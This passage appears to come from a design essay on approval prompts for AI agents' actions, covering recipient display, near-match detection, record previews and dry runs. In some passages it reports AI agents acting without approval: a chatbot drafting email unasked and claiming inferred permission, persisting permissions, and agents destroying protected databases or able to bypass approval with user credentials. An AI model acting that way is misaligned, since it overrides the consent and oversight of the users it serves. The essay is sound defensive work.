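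A client has the exact call but often can't interpret it. If the recipient argument is `contact_482`, only the server can identify the contact. The Model Context Protocol lets a server reply to a call with a question for the user, and the client then sends the call again with the answer. A post on the protocol's blog gives the example "Delete 3 files?" The file names, a, b and c, are in an encoded field that comes with the question, and the protocol forbids clients to inspect that field. The approver therefore sees only the number, although the server could have put the names in the question.

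The client sends the call twice in this exchange, and the second version might differ from the first. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) therefore recommends almost the same check as the hash above. The server should put the user's identity, a short expiry time and a hash of the call's "salient parameters" into the encoded field, and reject a second call that doesn't match. If the field affects what the user may do, the server must also protect it against tampering. These measures do not make an approval single-use, so a server that needs this has to enforce it separately. They also cover only questions the server asks, not the client's own confirmation prompt.

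Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025, last updated in September 2026) is Amazon Web Services' design guidance for such prompts. One sample prompt asks to run `list_pull_requests`, a tool that lists proposed code changes. It shows a short description, with the server, the tool and the exact arguments under "Request details". The details section is optional, and the guidance recommends keeping it collapsed until clicked so that the prompt stays compact. Few approvers are likely to open it, just as few people open the help links on Chrome's warnings. The guidance also doesn't require code to write the description from the call. Its sample for a software release is better because it lists the service, the version and the live environment directly on the prompt.

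The same guidance lets the approver choose "Allow for this chat", which approves every later call to the same tool in that conversation, whatever its arguments. Someone who chooses it when the agent emails a colleague about lunch has also approved the contract email to Northgate. "Allow this time" approves only the call with the arguments shown, but it leads to more prompts.

*User confirmation*, from the business automation company Workato, describes a closer match. Before a Workato agent changes a record, the prompt shows the action and the values the agent has prepared, and the user can correct them. If nobody is there to answer the prompt, the action does not run. The prompt is meant to catch errors such as choosing the wrong ticket when a user has mentioned two ticket numbers in one conversation. Workato also recommends checking that the values are "human-readable, not internal IDs or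 system codes". That advice suits the PocketOS case, where the volume ID meant nothing to a person, but a readable name alone would not distinguish the two Riveras.

Workato also suggests instructing the agent to summarise the request before it calls the tool. This can reveal missing information early, but the user reads the agent's summary before the confirmation prompt and may assume the prompt only repeats it.

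Michael and Roesner tested their five commercial agents as part of a wider survey of 21 systems, proposed from 2024 to 2026, that let users set permissions for agents. They sorted the systems by how users state a rule, how software turns it into an internal rule, and how it enforces that rule. Only three of the 21 relied on asking the user to judge actions as they came up, whereas four of the five commercial agents did so at least some of the time. Twelve of the 21 enforced their rules without leaving the judgement to a language model, but none came with a proof that its enforcement code worked correctly. The survey did not compare what the prompts displayed, so it doesn't show how many included the resolved target.

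Audits in 2026 also found coding agents that did not tie an approval to the action that then ran. Michael and Roesner's tests found milder mismatches between what the screen showed and what the software did. They reproduced the Claude chatbot's unapproved email draft at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. When they asked the chatbot why it had not sought approval, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, a prompt asking for permission to delete files in a folder indicated that starting a new task would end the permission. But the old task kept the permission and could use it again if the user reopened that task. The stored permission had no end date, so a warning built from it would not have shown one.

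## Showing full addresses and identifiers instead of display names

A gate that builds its prompt from the call has the exact address, and the designer must decide how much of it to show. The full address always distinguishes the two Riveras on the screen, but people are poor at comparing long strings, and they get worse as the strings get longer.

### Four versions of one prompt

Suppose again that the user means the lawyer at Harlan Legal and the agent has picked the former colleague at Northgate. The shortest prompt shows only the display name:

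```
To:  Alex Rivera
```

Adding the full address gives the approver something to check:

```
To:  Alex Rivera <alex.rivera@northgate.example>
```

An approver who reads to the end of the line and knows where the lawyer works can now stop the email. But the name comes first and matches what the approver expects, so some will stop reading there. Putting the address on its own line above the name would probably help a little and has no drawback.

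On a phone or in a narrow window, software often shortens the address:

```
To:  alex.rivera@…
```

If two email addresses differ only after the @ sign, a prompt that cuts off that part is as useless as one that shows only a name. A program that must shorten an email address should cut the part before the @ instead.

The longest version adds facts from the address book and the mailbox:

```
To:            alex.rivera@northgate.example
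Contact:       Alex Rivera
Organisation:  Northgate
Relationship:  outside your company
Last contact:  14 months ago
```

An approver who can't remember the lawyer's address may still notice the mistake from other facts in the prompt, but each fact helps only in some cases. "Outside your company" looks right for either Rivera because both work elsewhere, though it would expose the error if the user had meant a current colleague. "14 months ago" is a strong hint if the lawyer wrote yesterday, but if the user and the former colleague had been in touch last week, a recent date would wrongly reassure the approver.

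A gate could choose which facts to show instead of printing a fixed list. It would search the address book for other people called Alex Rivera, find the lawyer, and show the field where the two records differ, here the organisation. It could add "You have another Alex Rivera, at Harlan Legal." This works only if the gate's search returns both records, and Zhao and colleagues' experiments showed what happens when a lookup returns only one.

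When only machines use an identifier, people reading the prompt must rely almost entirely on added facts to recognize the target. In the PocketOS case, the prompt could have shown a line such as "live database, last written one minute ago" beside the volume ID. The ID still belongs on the prompt because two volumes can have the same label.

### How well people compare long strings

In 2007, researchers at Queensland University of Technology in Australia tested whether bank customers notice a wrong account number. Many banks texted customers a one-time code with the payment details, and customers approved the payment by copying the code into the bank's website. Customers were supposed to notice if malicious software on their computer had redirected the payment, because the text message would show the wrong account number.

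Researchers built a simulated bank, asked people to play customers, and changed the account number in some of the text messages. *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), the university's press release, reports that 21% of payments went through when five or more digits had changed and 61% when a single digit had. The published paper, *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008), concludes that the text-message method stops certain attacks but stays vulnerable to other obvious ones. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) describes the smaller change as one digit in eight and the larger as half the digits, which would be four rather than five or more. This discrepancy hardly matters because the gap between 21% and 61% is so wide.

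The closest later evidence comes from cryptography. Users of messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal can compare key fingerprints to check that nobody is intercepting their messages. A key fingerprint is a string, 60 digits long in these two apps, that the app computes from both users' encryption keys. An attacker's fingerprint will differ, but an attacker with enough computing power can search for keys whose fingerprint is nearly the same.

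Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023), in *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, showed 162 people pairs of numbers side by side and asked whether each pair matched. Each person saw 20 pairs, all of the same length. Twelve pairs were identical, four were completely different, and four differed only in one block of five digits just after the middle. People accepted 13.2% of the near matches at 20 digits, 30.9% at 40 digits and 43.5% at 60. They rarely rejected identical numbers (0.9 to 2.7% of the time).

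At 60 digits, 21 of the 54 participants spotted all four near matches and 17 missed all four. The 43.5% therefore combines people who checked every block with people who probably checked only some. Turner and colleagues also excluded 22 people who got one of the completely different pairs wrong, so the figures leave out the least attentive participants. The median time for 60 digits was 10.7 seconds when the numbers were identical and 3.4 seconds when they had nothing in common, since people can stop at the first difference. Careful checking is therefore slowest when nothing is wrong, which is the usual case for someone approving an agent's actions.

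Length alone can't explain the bank result. Turner and colleagues cite a 30-person study of six-digit numbers in which nobody accepted a wrong number, yet most of the QUT payments with one wrong digit in eight went through. This is probably because participants in the fingerprint studies only had to compare numbers, whereas the bank's customers were trying to make a payment and needed only the code from the message. An approver is in the same position as the customers, because they want the email to go out.

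Changing the format of a string helps somewhat. Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, showed 1,047 people a business card beside a phone, each displaying a security code, and asked whether the codes matched. The study used six code formats, all holding the same amount of data. In one comparison out of ten, the codes differed but matched at the beginning, at the end and in part of the middle.

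| Format | Near matches accepted | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal (digits and the letters a to f) | 10.4% | 11.2 s |
| Base32 (letters and digits) | 8.5% | 10.2 s |
| Digits only | 6.3% | 10.6 s |
| Words from the PGP list | 8.8% | 13.0 s |
| Common words from film subtitles | 5.8% | 8.7 s |
| Generated sentences | 3.0% | 12.3 s |

Sentences did clearly better than every other format except common words, where the difference could be chance. These miss rates are much lower than Turner and colleagues', and lower than the 35% for 48-digit numbers in *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (Tan, Bauer and colleagues, 2017). Turner and colleagues suggest that Dechand's participants were unusually attentive. In a pilot, Dechand and colleagues found that people caught far more attacks when attacks came often, so attacks that appear one time in ten should still be easier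 to catch than misdirected emails in an office where one in 100 goes astray.

The result for words may not apply to email addresses, even though they contain readable names, because Dechand and colleagues told participants that attackers would change whole words and never the spelling. The dangerous email addresses differ by small changes in spelling, as `harlan-legal.example` does from `harlanlegal.example`. Approvers also seldom have the correct address on screen, so they have to compare from memory. Showing the full address therefore gives them a fair chance of noticing a different company's name, such as Northgate, but a poor chance of noticing a stray hyphen.

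Nobody in Dechand and colleagues' study spotted a near match in under four seconds. Many people who clicked through Chrome's warning took far less time. An approver who clicks that fast may notice an unfamiliar company name, but hasn't compared the address or identifier character by character.

Software can also turn a key into a picture. Dechand and colleagues review two earlier studies in which people compared such pictures quickly and accurately. But nobody can read a picture out over the phone, and it excludes people who can't see it. The more basic problem for an agent's prompt is that a pattern computed from an email address means nothing to an approver who has never seen it before.

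### What shortening hides

Cryptocurrency users have lost large sums because their software shows only the ends of an address. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, an account's address is a string of 40 hexadecimal digits, and the programs that hold people's accounts, called wallets, usually display only the first and last few. These are two addresses that Guan and Li (2025), in *Ethereum Crypto Wallets under Address Poisoning*, generated for a test:

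```
0x46F0196EdBb29Bd3715E7F556c8633efDe1D0Dd9
0x46F0042749ad2383471639b57833cd80bf1f0Dd9
```

A wallet that shows four digits at each end displays both as `0x46F0…0Dd9`.

In an address poisoning attack, a thief sees in the public record of payments that someone has paid a supplier. The thief creates an address with the same first and last digits as the supplier's, then makes a tiny or fake transfer that puts this lookalike into the victim's payment history. The next time the victim pays the supplier, they may copy the lookalike address, and nobody can reverse the payment.

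The attacker finds the lookalike by creating random addresses until one fits. Each digit has 16 possible values, so matching d digits of one address takes about 16^d tries. If any of r different addresses will do, it takes about

16^d ÷ r

tries. For four digits at each end, d is 8 and 16^8 is about 4.3 billion. Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, measured how fast ordinary hardware creates addresses. At their speeds, a laptop would need about 15 hours to match one chosen address and a single graphics processor about eight seconds. An attacker who is content to imitate any one of a million addresses needs a millionth of the work. Matching all 40 digits is out of reach, so the attack works only because people look at part of the address.

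Tsuchiya and colleagues searched Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain from July 2022 to June 2024 and found about 270 million address-poisoning attempts against 17 million targets. Of these attempts, 6,633 succeeded, bringing in at least $83.8 million. Only about one attempt in 40,000 worked, but this is little evidence that people check addresses carefully, since many targets may never have copied an address from their history. An attempt costs about a dollar on Ethereum and a cent on Binance Smart Chain.

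Showing a few more digits may not help much. When several lookalike addresses targeted the same victim, the one closest to the real address succeeded more often than chance would predict, as did the one that arrived first. Across all the lookalikes, though, closer imitations did not clearly succeed more often. The most capable group of attackers matched as many as 20 digits. Tsuchiya and colleagues still recommend that wallets show more of the address, but the added digits are in the middle, where Turner and colleagues' participants missed them.

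An agent could make the same mistake. If someone asked it to "pay Alex the same as last month", it would search the payment history, where the attacker has planted the lookalike address, and might take the most recent entry. A prompt that shows only `0x46F0…0Dd9` would then look familiar to the approver, making them more likely to approve the payment to the attacker.

### Letting software make the comparison

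Based on their bank experiment, Alzomai and colleagues proposed that a phone, rather than the customer, should compare the account numbers. The customer would photograph the payment on the computer screen, and the phone would read the account number from the photo and report whether it matched the one in the bank's text message. An iPhone of the time read the details correctly in 49 of 60 trials. An agent's gate can make this comparison without a camera because it already has the recipient's address and the user's contacts as text.

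The gate can measure how close two addresses are by their edit distance, the number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. For `harlanlegal.example` and `harlan-legal.example` it is 1. If a recipient is not a known contact but is within one or two edits of someone who is, the gate can hold the email and show the two together:

```
Sending to:     alex.rivera@harlan-legal.example
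                                  ^
Known contact:  alex.rivera@harlanlegal.example
```

The mark under the hyphen shows the approver where the difference is, so they only have to decide whether it matters. Dechand and colleagues kept the font and colour of their codes fixed, so their results can't show how much highlighting would help. The software must compare the underlying character codes, not the shapes, because attackers sometimes replace a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one that looks identical even to an attentive approver.

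This check would not catch the Northgate error, because `northgate` does not resemble `harlanlegal` and the former colleague is a known contact. The gate would need another rule, such as a warning whenever two contacts share a display name. That warning would also appear on every correct email to the lawyer, so the user would soon learn to ignore it.

Near-match warnings suit wallet addresses better than email addresses. Wallet addresses are practically random, so an unrelated new address has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching a given old one on eight particular hexadecimal digits, and nearly every near match is therefore an attack. Email addresses at the same firm are often similar, such as `accounts@` and `account@`, so a large company would see many harmless near matches, and a designer would have to tune the rule.

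Few wallets had such checks when Guan and Li tested 53 of them. They tried to send money to a notorious thief's address, which a public blockchain site had already flagged, and to the lookalike they had generated. Four wallets asked for an extra confirmation because the recipient was unknown, four showed a reminder that the user could ignore, and 42 gave no warning. The other three (Bybit, Ctrl and OKX) displayed a clear warning, but only for the flagged address, and a list of known thieves' addresses can't protect users from newly created ones.

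MetaMask was one of those 42 wallets. According to its help page *Address poisoning scams*, the wallet now compares the destination with the user's history and shows a blocking warning if, for example, the first four and last four characters match a known address but the middle differs. It also warns about any address the user has never dealt with. Most first payments are legitimate, so this second warning will usually be a false alarm. If the two warnings look alike, people who get used to dismissing the false alarms could click through the serious one too.

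### Checking the payee's name with the bank

Banks can also check the payee's name against the account, because the payee's bank knows who owns it. Under the UK's Confirmation of Payee, which the largest banks introduced in 2020, a customer enters the payee's name along with the account number. Before the payment goes out, the customer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name and number match. The customer then sees whether the name matches, nearly matches (with the real name shown), doesn't match, or couldn't be checked, and can still make the payment in every case.

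Under a similar EU rule, banks in the euro area have had to offer the check free of charge for transfers in euros since 9 October 2025. Business customers may opt out when they submit many payments as one batch. An agent that pays a company's suppliers would often work in batches, so its payments could skip the check when a person is least likely to look at each payee.

This check spares people the comparison that the QUT participants did badly. Nobody has to remember eight digits, and "This account belongs to A. Rivera Trading Ltd" is much easier to judge than a number. The check also works for new payees because it needs no record of earlier payments.

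The name check's effect on fraud is harder to measure. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted about £583 million in losses in 2021 from payments that fraudsters tricked customers into making, more than in 2020, although the biggest banks already had the check. By 2024 the figure was about £451 million. These totals include scams in which the name matches, such as a purchase from a dishonest seller, and scams in which the fraudster talks the victim past the warning. They also reflect many other changes, so they don't isolate the check's effect. When the UK regulator extended the scheme to about 400 more firms, one of its reasons was that fraud was moving to accounts at firms that did not take part.

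When an agent makes a payment, the usefulness of the bank's name check depends on where the agent got the name. Suppose the user says "Pay Alex Rivera £2,000", and the agent picks the wrong Rivera's record and copies both the name and the account number from it. The bank will report a match because the name and number belong to the same person. The gate could help more by sending the fullest description the user gave, such as "Alex Rivera, Harlan Legal", but banks match account holders' names and could not use the employer. The check therefore works well against a wrong digit or a thief's account number on a real supplier's invoice, but is nearly useless when two people have the same name.

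### Faces and other recognisable cues

A doctor with several patients' records open can easily order a drug for the wrong patient. To catch this, some hospitals interrupt the doctor with an alert or require them to type the patient's initials or number, which takes time and can lead to alert fatigue. Hospitals have also put patients' photographs at the top of their records. This requires no extra click, and people recognise familiar faces far better than they compare numbers.

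*Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) covers 2.6 million orders in a Boston emergency department, 23% of them placed with the patient's photograph on the screen. The study estimated errors by counting cases in which someone cancelled an order within ten minutes and placed the same order for another patient within the next ten. At least three-quarters of such cases are real wrong-patient orders, according to earlier validation work. There were 133 such cases per 100,000 orders with a photograph and 186 per 100,000 without, a rate 28% lower with a photograph. After adjustment for factors such as how ill the patient was, the odds were 43% lower with a photograph.

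The hospital did not assign photographs at random. The sickest patients were less likely to have one, but they also had fewer wrong-patient orders, so this made the photographs look less useful than they were. Staff who knew about the campaign may have taken more care for reasons other than the photographs. The measure counts only errors that somebody noticed and fixed within minutes, so it can't show whether photographs reduced unnoticed errors.

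Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found much the same in three children's hospitals, where the odds of a wrong-patient event were 40% lower when the record had a photograph. After the hospitals introduced photographs everywhere, the overall rate fell by about a quarter, from 31.9 to 24.3 per 100,000 ordering sessions. Photographs alone probably don't explain a drop that large. They were present in 17% of sessions over the whole study. Even if all of those sessions came after the full launch, they would be roughly a third of the sessions in that period, and 40% fewer events in a third of sessions would lower the total by about 13%.

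Two observational studies found similar results in different kinds of hospital, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain. A photograph works because the doctor has usually just seen the patient. Someone who has met the lawyer would probably notice the former colleague's face on a prompt, but the photograph would not help someone who knows the lawyer only by email. Cues also fail when the targets look alike. The children's hospitals did not photograph babies under six months, and Rzewnicki and colleagues say it is unclear how well photographs would work for patients with so few distinguishing features.

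Other targets can have visual cues that serve the same purpose as a person's face. A red border could mark the live environment on every screen where staff use it, and a customer's record could show the company's logo. The picture has to come from the organisation's own records, because many mail programs display a picture that the sender chose, so a thief who registers `harlan-legal.example` can easily upload the lawyer's photograph too.

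## Previewing the records an action will affect

An approver can recognise one person from a face or a full address, but not each of the 200 people in a group like "the inactive customers", so the approver has to judge the selection rule by the records it matched. Before anything changes, a preview shows how many records matched, their totals, and a few rows that deserve a closer look.

### Fixing the list before anyone approves it

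A gate can build a preview in four steps.

1. Run the selection as a read-only query, which returns the matching records and changes nothing.
2. Store the IDs of those records as a fixed list.
3. Show the approver the count, a total, a sample of rows and the outliers, which are the rows least like the rest.
4. After approval, act on the stored list instead of running the query again.

Tools that compute a whole plan of changes do much of this themselves, but an ordinary database needs only a few lines of SQL, the language that most databases use. This query finds customers who have not logged in for 90 days:

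```sql
SELECT id FROM customers
WHERE last_login IS NULL OR last_login < DATE '2026-09-06';
```

The gate saves the 200 IDs in a table, here called `frozen_ids`, that the agent cannot edit. Once the approver agrees, the gate runs the deletion inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database either keeps as a whole or discards as a whole:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM frozen_ids WHERE request = 417)
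  AND (last_login IS NULL OR last_login < DATE '2026-09-06')
RETURNING id;
-- the gate compares the returned IDs with the stored list
COMMIT;   -- or ROLLBACK, which undoes the deletion
```

The stored list limits which customers can be deleted, and the repeated condition rechecks their login dates. The gate has to compare the number of records deleted with the number approved, because the database won't treat a mismatch as an error. In PostgreSQL, for example, a deletion succeeds even if it removes no rows. The transaction should open only after the approver has answered, or it could keep 200 customer records locked until the answer arrives.

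If only 199 IDs come back from a deletion, the gate can usually commit and report the missing customer, since everything it deleted was on the approved list. If the action splits a fixed bonus among 200 people, the gate should roll back, because everyone's share has changed. Stopping at every mismatch can also abandon work that could safely continue. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a case in which another process deleted some rows just before a program updated them. When an update that should have changed one row changed none, the program abandoned the whole batch before sending any messages. The repaired version selects the row by its ID, checks its status again, and carries on if there is nothing left to change.

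In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) ran 16 kinds of operation on PostgreSQL while a second program changed the data at the worst moment. When the software checked the data and then wrote to it in a separate step, 45.5% of all decisions led to an unsafe write. Checking the condition inside the write itself, as the deletion above does, led to none in the planned scenarios and blocked none of the 1,600 cases in which the change was harmless. A stricter check, which refused the write whenever the record's version number had changed, was just as safe but blocked 80% of the harmless cases. However, a condition protects only against the hazards it covers, and it failed to stop any of the five extra hazards it didn't mention. The deletion above would likewise still include the five paying customers, since they still haven't logged in.

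Some database systems can't roll back every command. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, applied the same scripted mistakes to four database systems. Rolling back a `DELETE` restored the rows on all four, but rolling back a `DROP`, which removes an entire table, did not restore the table on MySQL or MariaDB. Those two systems commit automatically before a `DROP`, so the table is gone before anyone can compare a count.

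An agent that can log in to the database directly could also bypass the preview and approval. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) therefore give the credential for the final action only to the component that checks the approval. They note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where they can access the user's own credentials. They tested their design by replaying 271,035 logged traces. This shows that the design is feasible, but not whether it helps approvers catch more errors.

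### What a count and a total catch

Showing the number of affected records can help an approver notice that an action covers far too many. Suppose the company has 2,600 customers and the agent writes 9 days instead of 90, so the query returns 1,900 customers. An approver who expected a couple of hundred will probably stop, but one with no expectation may not. The gate should therefore show the count with a familiar comparison, such as "1,900 of 2,600 customers (73%)" or "last month's clean-up deleted 180".

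Showing what share of all records an action will affect is most useful when a filter fails completely. In February 2026, the network company Cloudflare ran a new clean-up task meant to find blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked it to remove. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task sent the filter `pending_delete` without a value, and the server treated this as a request for every block. The task had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it, and the repair took until late that evening. Nobody had to approve the deletions, but a prompt showing "4,306 of 4,306" would have been hard to misread.

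Some commands contain no filter to preview. In Valkey, an in-memory database, `FLUSHDB` empties whichever numbered database the program is connected to. Kaya and colleagues put the live data in number 0, where every connection starts, and the test data in number 1. Their agents, which ran on small models, destroyed protected live data in 57 of 432 runs on Valkey, and in 23 of those 57 the cause was a `FLUSHDB` meant for the test data. A gate has to find out which database the connection is using and count the entries there, because the command doesn't name the database.

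The record count can also be right while the amounts are wrong. For example, an agent refunding €25 to each of 200 customers through a tool that expects cents should send 2,500 per customer. If it converts the amount from euros to cents twice, it will send 250,000, or €2,500 per customer. The count is still 200, but the total is €500,000 instead of €5,000.

A total is most useful when the approver knows what it should be. Customers who have left pay nothing, so the current monthly revenue from them should be zero. If the five active customers on the list pay €390 a month each, the preview would show €1,950, and the approver could spot an error that they could not see from a count of 200.

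### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London was shown a total more than 3,000 times too large and clicked "OK". The firm is part of the group that had misdirected the Revlon payment two years earlier. Two regulators later fined it about £62 million between them: the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees UK markets (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2024), and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

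A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. Previewing only the number of stocks would not have exposed the error, because 349 is a normal number for that index whatever the basket's value.

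The trader checked the total in a field that normally multiplies the units by the index price. The price feed was down that morning, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the figure the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader didn't look at them. If a preview can't compute a total, it should display an error and stop, because a plausible wrong number is more likely to mislead the user than a blank field.

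A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with 18 lines visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft. The only warning about the value of the whole basket was at the bottom, and it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "Wave notional" means the basket's total value. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down.

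The hard blocks then cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion, because each was above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The other 291 orders were each small enough to pass. A last box, titled "Final Trade Confirmation", showed the number of orders (291) and their total value (about $196 billion), and the trader clicked "OK".

This last screen did nearly everything that a preview should. It was short, gave a count and a correct total, and described the orders that would really go out. But the trader either didn't read the total or didn't take it in. The notices don't explain why. The screen apparently didn't compare the total with the intended $58 million, and the trader had just seen what looked like that figure elsewhere. Habituation probably contributed too. After an earlier mistake in 2020, described in the PRA's notice, a trader on the same kind of desk reported that the warning pop-up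 appeared frequently because of routine data problems. The law firm Linklaters, in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, suggests that the screen itself may have trained traders to dismiss it.

Eleven minutes after the pop-up, the same trader opened another system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected a position of plus $1.075 billion and saw minus $800 million, falling fast. They found the mistake and cancelled the orders at 09:10. By then an automated program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, several European indices had briefly dropped, and the firm had lost $48 million. This time the trader was looking for a specific number. One case can't prove much, but it suggests that a gate should ask for the expected total early, perhaps when the user gives the instruction, and later show it beside the actual total.

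According to the FCA, a limit on the value of the whole basket would have cancelled every order. Such a limit works even if nobody reads the screen. The firm's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the London desk got its own, set at $4 billion, 11 days after the error.

### How much a random sample reveals

The approver could check whether a few records from the list belong there. This works if the rule is badly wrong. If half of the 200 customers are active, ten random rows will almost certainly include several active ones. In the running example, only five are active, so ten random rows will usually include none.

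Suppose a list has N records, of which k are wrong, and the preview shows n of them at random. The chance that at least one wrong record appears is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With N = 200, k = 5 and n = 10, it is easier to count the places where the five wrong records could be. The chance that all five are among the 190 rows the preview leaves out is

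(190 × 189 × 188 × 187 × 186) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.77

so the sample shows at least one of them about 23% of the time.

| Wrong records among 200 | Chance that 10 random rows show at least one | Rows needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 190 |
| 5 | 23% | 90 |
| 20 | 66% | 27 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 5 |

These figures cover only whether a wrong record appears on the screen. An approver who overlooks half of the wrong rows shown would notice a wrong record only about 72% of the time, even with a 90-row sample, and few people would read 90 rows carefully.

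A random sample is no less likely to include a wrong record when the list is longer, as long as the share of wrong records stays the same. Ten random rows from a list of 20,000 with 500 wrong records include at least one of them about 22% of the time. If only five of the 20,000 are wrong, a 95% chance of including at least one takes about 9,000 rows. Random samples are therefore useful for catching errors in the rule itself, which usually affect many records, but almost useless for catching a handful of exceptions.

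### Putting the suspicious rows first

A program can read all 200 records, so the preview doesn't have to be a random sample. If the gate sorts the list by date of last payment, newest first, the five active customers included by mistake will be near the top. Some customers who really have left may also have paid a final bill recently. If there are eight of them, the 13 most recent payers include all five active customers, so a preview of the top ten always shows at least two of the five. A random ten would have only a 23% chance of including even one.

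The gate must sort by something that the selection rule did not use. Sorting by last login would be pointless, because the rule picked these customers for not logging in and all 200 look alike in that column. Payments, open support requests and contract dates are independent evidence of whether a customer is still there. The gate can also count each conflict and put it in words:

```
Delete customers (live database)
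Records:           200 of 2,600 (8%)
Last clean-up:     180
Monthly revenue:   €1,950   (expected: €0)
Check first:       13 paid in the last 30 days
    #1184  Brightwater Dental    1 Dec 2026
    #0732  Osei Logistics        1 Dec 2026
    ... 11 more
```

For other actions, a different order is useful. Refunds can be listed with the largest amount first, and emails with recipients outside the company first. Outliers, such as one refund of €4,000 among 199 of €25, also belong at the top.

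Citigroup had learned a similar lesson before the 2022 error. In May 2018, its staff were working in sequence through alerts that the system did not rank by value. They dealt with a rejected order to buy 3.5 million shares but didn't see the alert for the matching sell order until after the market's closing auction, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Its review concluded that the system should rank alerts by value and urgency. In 2022, the order-entry pop-up in a different system still had its most important line at the bottom.

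Ranking finds only the kinds of error that the designer foresaw, a limitation that random sampling doesn't share. For example, a customer who prepaid for three years shows no recent payment and would appear at the bottom of the list. A few random rows below the ranked ones take up little space and give unforeseen errors some chance of appearing. The designer should choose the sort order in advance, because an agent that misunderstood "inactive" may well misjudge which columns matter.

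When an action affects only a few items, a preview can list them all. Kaya and colleagues told their agents to tidy up a live database by removing everything except five tables that the application used. The list of tables to keep left out `orders_backup`, a copy of the orders. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite, the agents destroyed protected rows in 81 to 83% of runs, mostly by dropping that copy. The agents were following the instruction literally, so this was arguably the user's mistake. A preview could have named every table in a few lines, and the user could have seen the word "backup" and reconsidered.

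### Effects that the list leaves out

An approver who checks all 200 customer records may still not know everything the deletion will remove. Databases often link records, such as invoices to customers, and a designer can set up a cascading delete, so that deleting a customer also deletes its invoices. Deleting the 200 customers might also delete 3,140 invoices, including some that the tax authorities require the company to keep.

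The row count in the transaction can also leave this out. In SQLite, a small database built into many apps, the function that reports how many rows a statement changed omits rows deleted through such links. The gate would get the expected count of 200 and commit. SQLite's separate running total does include those rows, so a gate can compare the two.

It is better to count the linked records before asking for approval. The database records which tables refer to which, so the gate can find every table that refers to `customers`, count the rows that belong to the 200 IDs, and repeat the search for any tables that refer to those. The preview can then include a line such as "Also deletes 3,140 invoices and 412 support requests". In Cloudflare's outage, the clean-up task also deleted the settings that tied address blocks to particular services. Many customers whose settings survived could restore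 their own connections from a control panel, but engineers had to restore the settings for about 300 blocks by hand.

Triggers are harder to preview. A trigger is code that the database runs automatically when a record changes, and it can do almost anything, so reading the links won't reveal its effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an approved request to mark invoice 4711 as paid. A trigger also adds a notification that nobody approved, and the database reports success. The paper's system, EffectMatch, runs the change in a transaction that it holds open, compares every resulting change with the approved ones, and rolls everything back if there is an extra notification.

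EffectMatch let through all the correct runs in 12 business tasks and rejected every mismatch in 39 combinations of a task and a planted fault, each tried three times. The team planted the faults itself, so the results don't show how the system would handle effects nobody anticipated. EffectMatch also won't start unless it can account for every route by which a change could escape, which is safe but would rule out some databases. The approved list of changes has to come from the user or the application's rules, because an agent that wrote the list from its own call would approve its own mistakes.

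Email has its own version of a cascade. A prompt that shows `deal-team@ourfirm.example` in full has named exactly one address, but the mail system will deliver the contract to everyone in the group. If the former colleague at Northgate joined that group for an old project and nobody removed them, the contract reaches the rival after all. The gate should expand the group, including any groups inside it, and show the result:

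```
To:  deal-team@ourfirm.example
     14 people, 2 outside your company:
     m.harlan@harlanlegal.example
     alex.rivera@northgate.example
```

Group membership can change between approval and delivery, just as the set of inactive customers can. The gate could address the email to the 14 people instead of the group, but then reply-all messages won't reach members who join later. When another company runs the group, the gate usually can't look up its members, so the prompt should show the number of recipients as unknown.

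## Dry runs that compute a plan before it is applied

The preview of the 200 customers shows only the effects its designer thought to query. Some tools can work out their own effects. A dry run computes what a command would change without changing anything, so the approver can read the result before the real run. The best-developed example is HashiCorp's Terraform, a program engineers use to create and change servers, databases and networks at cloud providers such as Amazon. Coding agents also run Terraform, where the wrong target can be a company's live database.

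### How Terraform computes a plan

Terraform works with three descriptions of the same infrastructure. The first is the configuration, a set of text files in which engineers list what should exist. The second is the state, Terraform's record of what it has created, which links each configuration entry to the ID of one real object. The third is the cloud provider's report of what exists now, which it returns when Terraform queries it.

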